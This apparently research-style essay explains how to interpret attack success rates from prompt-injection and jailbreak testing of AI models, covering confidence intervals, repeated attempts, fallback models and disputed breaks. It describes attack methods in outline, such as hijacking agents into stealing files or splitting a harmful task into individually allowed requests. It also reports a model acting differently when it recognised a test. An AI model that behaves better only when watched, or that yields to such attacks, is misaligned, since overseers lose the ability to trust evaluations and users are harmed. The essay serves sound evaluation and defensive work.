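| Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model on an injection benchmark | 1,804 competition attacks | 1, 10 and 15 | Thinking on; temperature not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5 in coding | Shade | 200 per scenario | Thinking on; temperature not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
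| No injection worked on Fable 5.1 in a browser with all safeguards on | Attacks found on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | Thinking on, high effort; temperature not stated | Software check | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fable 5.1 resists jailbreaks about as well as Fable 5 | Language model that can go back and retry | Up to 400 calls | Not stated | Software check | Eight | Error bars |
| GPT-6 Astra refuses more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
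| Repeated attempts hijack Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often | Injections for five tasks | 1 and 25 | Not stated | Whether the agent did the hidden task | Not stated | Not stated |
| People found a successful attack on each of 13 models | Attacks written by contestants | Over 250,000 in total | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Temperature is missing from every row, although it can strongly affect the attack success rate over many tries. Disclosed settings can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier Claude system cards had thinking switched on, because the default had changed. Anthropic corrected the labels in the Fable 5.1 card. Thinking can greatly affect the results. When Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without it.

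### From one attempt to 200

The next table compares the average success rate of a single attempt with the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts worked. The Opus 4.6 figures come from that model's system card, as reported by the technology news site VentureBeat.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, competition attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |
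| Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Fable 5.1, browser, without extra safeguards | 2.6% | 9% after 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use, Shade | 0.07% | 14% after 200 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older version of Shade | 9.3% | 78% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |

Two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in computer use succeeded (0.07%), but they occurred in two different scenarios out of 14 (14%). With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the 14% runs from about 2% to 43%, and more attempts at the same scenarios would not narrow it much.

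Anthropic considers 200 attempts a permissive test, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But the company also points out that an attacker could send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each inbox were an independent try with a success rate of 0.07%, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%.

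After 200 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages fit 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios. A difference of three scenarios could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25 at best), however many attempts the attacker made at each one.

CAISI's average success rate covers five hidden tasks that differ greatly in severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. It reached only 80% after 25 attempts, so some attacks must have had little or no chance of succeeding. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. For example, running a malicious script had a high success rate. Stealing data had a low one, but it could do far more damage than an unwanted email.

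### The success rate of one attack

Testers who report an attack's success rate need to specify the attack, requests, number of tries, settings and judge, and give a margin of error. Readers can sometimes work out the margin from the counts. For example, Anthropic reports that the competition attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in five of 7,124 attempts, or 0.07%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.02% to 0.16%.

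The 1.0% after 15 attempts is about what independent attempts at that rate would produce, so the same reasoning gives an interval of 0.3% to 2.4%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the attacks share only 37 scenarios.

The counts also help readers notice inconsistencies. When a classifier detects a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic reports a success rate of 1.13% when the older model answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 did. The overall rate should lie between the two, but the reported rate for one attempt is 0.6%. The figures may weight the scenarios differently or cover different sets of attempts.

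A model's failure rate can depend on which requests the test includes. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed StrongREJECT requests that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. Suppose a model fails on 6 of 300 requests, a rate of 2%. If the company drops 200 requests that no model fails, the rate rises to 6% even though the model hasn't changed. The smaller set can still be useful for comparing models, since all are tested on the same requests, but its failure rates don't apply to the original set.

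OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 Instant scored worse than its predecessor. Part of the drop came from errors by the automated grader, and the rest appeared to be a real decline on some requests about illegal activities.

### Which model is safer

A fair comparison requires the same scenarios and number of attempts for both models, and a judge that makes similar errors on each. Even then, the result may depend on the attack. The table shows Anthropic's results for two versions of Shade in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario and thinking switched on. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks.

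| Model | Older Shade, success per attempt | Newer Shade, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, by 7 percentage points, but less safe against the newer one, by 34 points. Chance in the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain the 34-point gap. Even if all 200 attempts at each scenario had the same outcome, leaving only 40 independent results per model, that gap would be nearly four standard errors. The 7-point gap would be little more than one standard error, so it may not reflect a real difference.

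Comparing the two versions also doesn't show how much chance in training the attacker affects the results, because Gray Swan changed the training deliberately. Measuring that effect would require training the same attacker several times with different seeds.

Fallbacks to an older model further complicate the comparison. In the tests with the newer Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so all the successes came from Opus 4.8's answers. The combined success rate of 56.9% is the relevant one for users, who get whichever model answers. But neither that rate nor the zero is a fair measure of Fable 5.1 alone, because the classifier had already diverted many of the attacks.

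A system prompt can reverse a ranking too. Anthropic sent several models harmful requests in seven languages without adding an attack. Through the API, with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.7% of the time and Opus 5 96.3%. On the Claude.ai chat service, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, the rates were 99.5% for Fable 5.1 and 98.5% for Opus 5. In both settings, the gap between the models is larger than the margins of error Anthropic gives, so anyone claiming that one model is safer has to name the product.

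Comparisons between companies also depend on which attacks are used. On the competition attacks, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on many models, and Anthropic left out models that contestants had targeted directly, since attacks tailored to them would make them look worse. This makes the comparison fairer for existing attacks, but it doesn't show how the models would rank against new attacks tailored to each.

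OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol also shows a large gap of 32.5 points, which would be statistically significant with as few as 30 requests per model. But an attacker's chance of success over many tries remains unclear. If 91.5% is the refusal rate for single tries and every other answer is harmful, the any-of-10 ASR could be anything from 8.5% to 59%, assuming independent tries. OpenAI makes the broader claim that Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. The refusal rates support this claim only for the jailbreaks used to measure them.

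### When every attempt fails

A rate of zero also has a margin of error. If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still leaves at least a 5% chance of this happening is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 failures and no successes, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 failures. (A two-sided 95% interval has a somewhat higher upper end, about 3.7/n, which gives 7% for 50 failures.)

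In the browser test with all safeguards on, Anthropic recorded no successes against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt would be about 0.3%. But attempts at the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. Treating each scenario as one trial gives an upper limit of 2.7% for the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within ten attempts. Even this limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of those an attacker would choose, but Anthropic picked them by hand.

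The limit also applies only to the attack tested. Nasr and colleagues tried a fixed injection on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, and it failed on all 80 tasks, which puts its success rate below about 4%. But their search succeeded on most of the same tasks.

Using more requests reduces sampling error but does not show how well untested attacks would work. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. The margin of error for a sample of that size is at most about 1 percentage point, but the test covers four families of automated attack, and a fifth could have a very different success rate.

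Ruling out success over many tries takes far more data. To show that fewer than 5% of attackers would succeed within 200 tries, testers would need about 11,700 independent tries without a single success.

### Evidence that attackers will rarely succeed

A fixed set of attacks can't establish that attackers will rarely succeed, because that claim also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known injections much better than the previous version, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of tasks and tried them on the remaining tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments.

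Safety tests should include skilled attackers who have a realistic budget and adapt to the system people will use. Anthropic hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyber misuse. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests but obtained no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. After sending more than 6,700 prompts, 10a Labs had obtained no output that could be used as a weapon.

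The 6,500 requests are evidence about how hard the safeguards were for two skilled teams to break. They don't justify using the 3/n rule to conclude that the success rate is below 0.05%, because many requests belonged to the same attempt and the testers could learn from earlier failures.

Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, useful for many tasks and much better than the attacker's existing tools. It also says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. The tests support these limited claims better than they would support a claim that attackers will rarely succeed.

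Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic found internal signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. The audits looked for misaligned behavior and did not measure attack success rates. But if a model is more careful when it recognizes a red-teaming test, its measured attack success rate will be too low.

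### When one break is enough

A reasonable objection to this statistical caution is that red teaming exists to find examples of failure. If one seed in 50 leads to a prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of a model, that prompt is a problem even if the other 49 produce no such prompt, because an attacker can run 50 seeds too. The developer also needs the prompt in order to fix the weakness.

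This argument is sound as long as someone confirms the break. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one contained only permitted work on finding and fixing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that were each allowed. Six of these produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with the help of a weaker model. Whether these four count as breaks depends on if the standard is the individual answers or what the attacker achieved.

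Developers have an interest in how such disputes turn out. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic also rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general information already public. Independent reviewers with access to the full record could settle cases like this more convincingly than either side.

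A confirmed break proves that a model can fail, however many other attacks were unsuccessful. A claim that a model is robust can still be overturned by later runs, because a search that fails with one seed may succeed with the next, as it did with restarts against image classifiers. Anyone who reports no breaks should therefore say how many runs there were, while a report of a break can leave out the unsuccessful seeds.

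Selective reporting can make a vulnerable model look safe if a developer publishes only the run in which the attack did worst. A red team that publishes only its best run out of 20 still demonstrates a real weakness, provided it doesn't present the run as typical.

A single successful attack does not show how often a model fails. CAISI reports at least one success against all 13 models in the 2026 competition. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, counts more than 272,000 attacks, or about 21,000 per model on average. If each attempt were independent and had a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, a model attacked 21,000 times would have about a 98% chance of failing at least once. At least one failure per model is therefore unsurprising, and this result alone cannot be used to rank the models.

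CAISI found large differences between models in how many attacks succeeded. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were also likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. This pattern is better evidence for ranking models than the fact that a model was broken, because it compares how different models respond to the same attacks.
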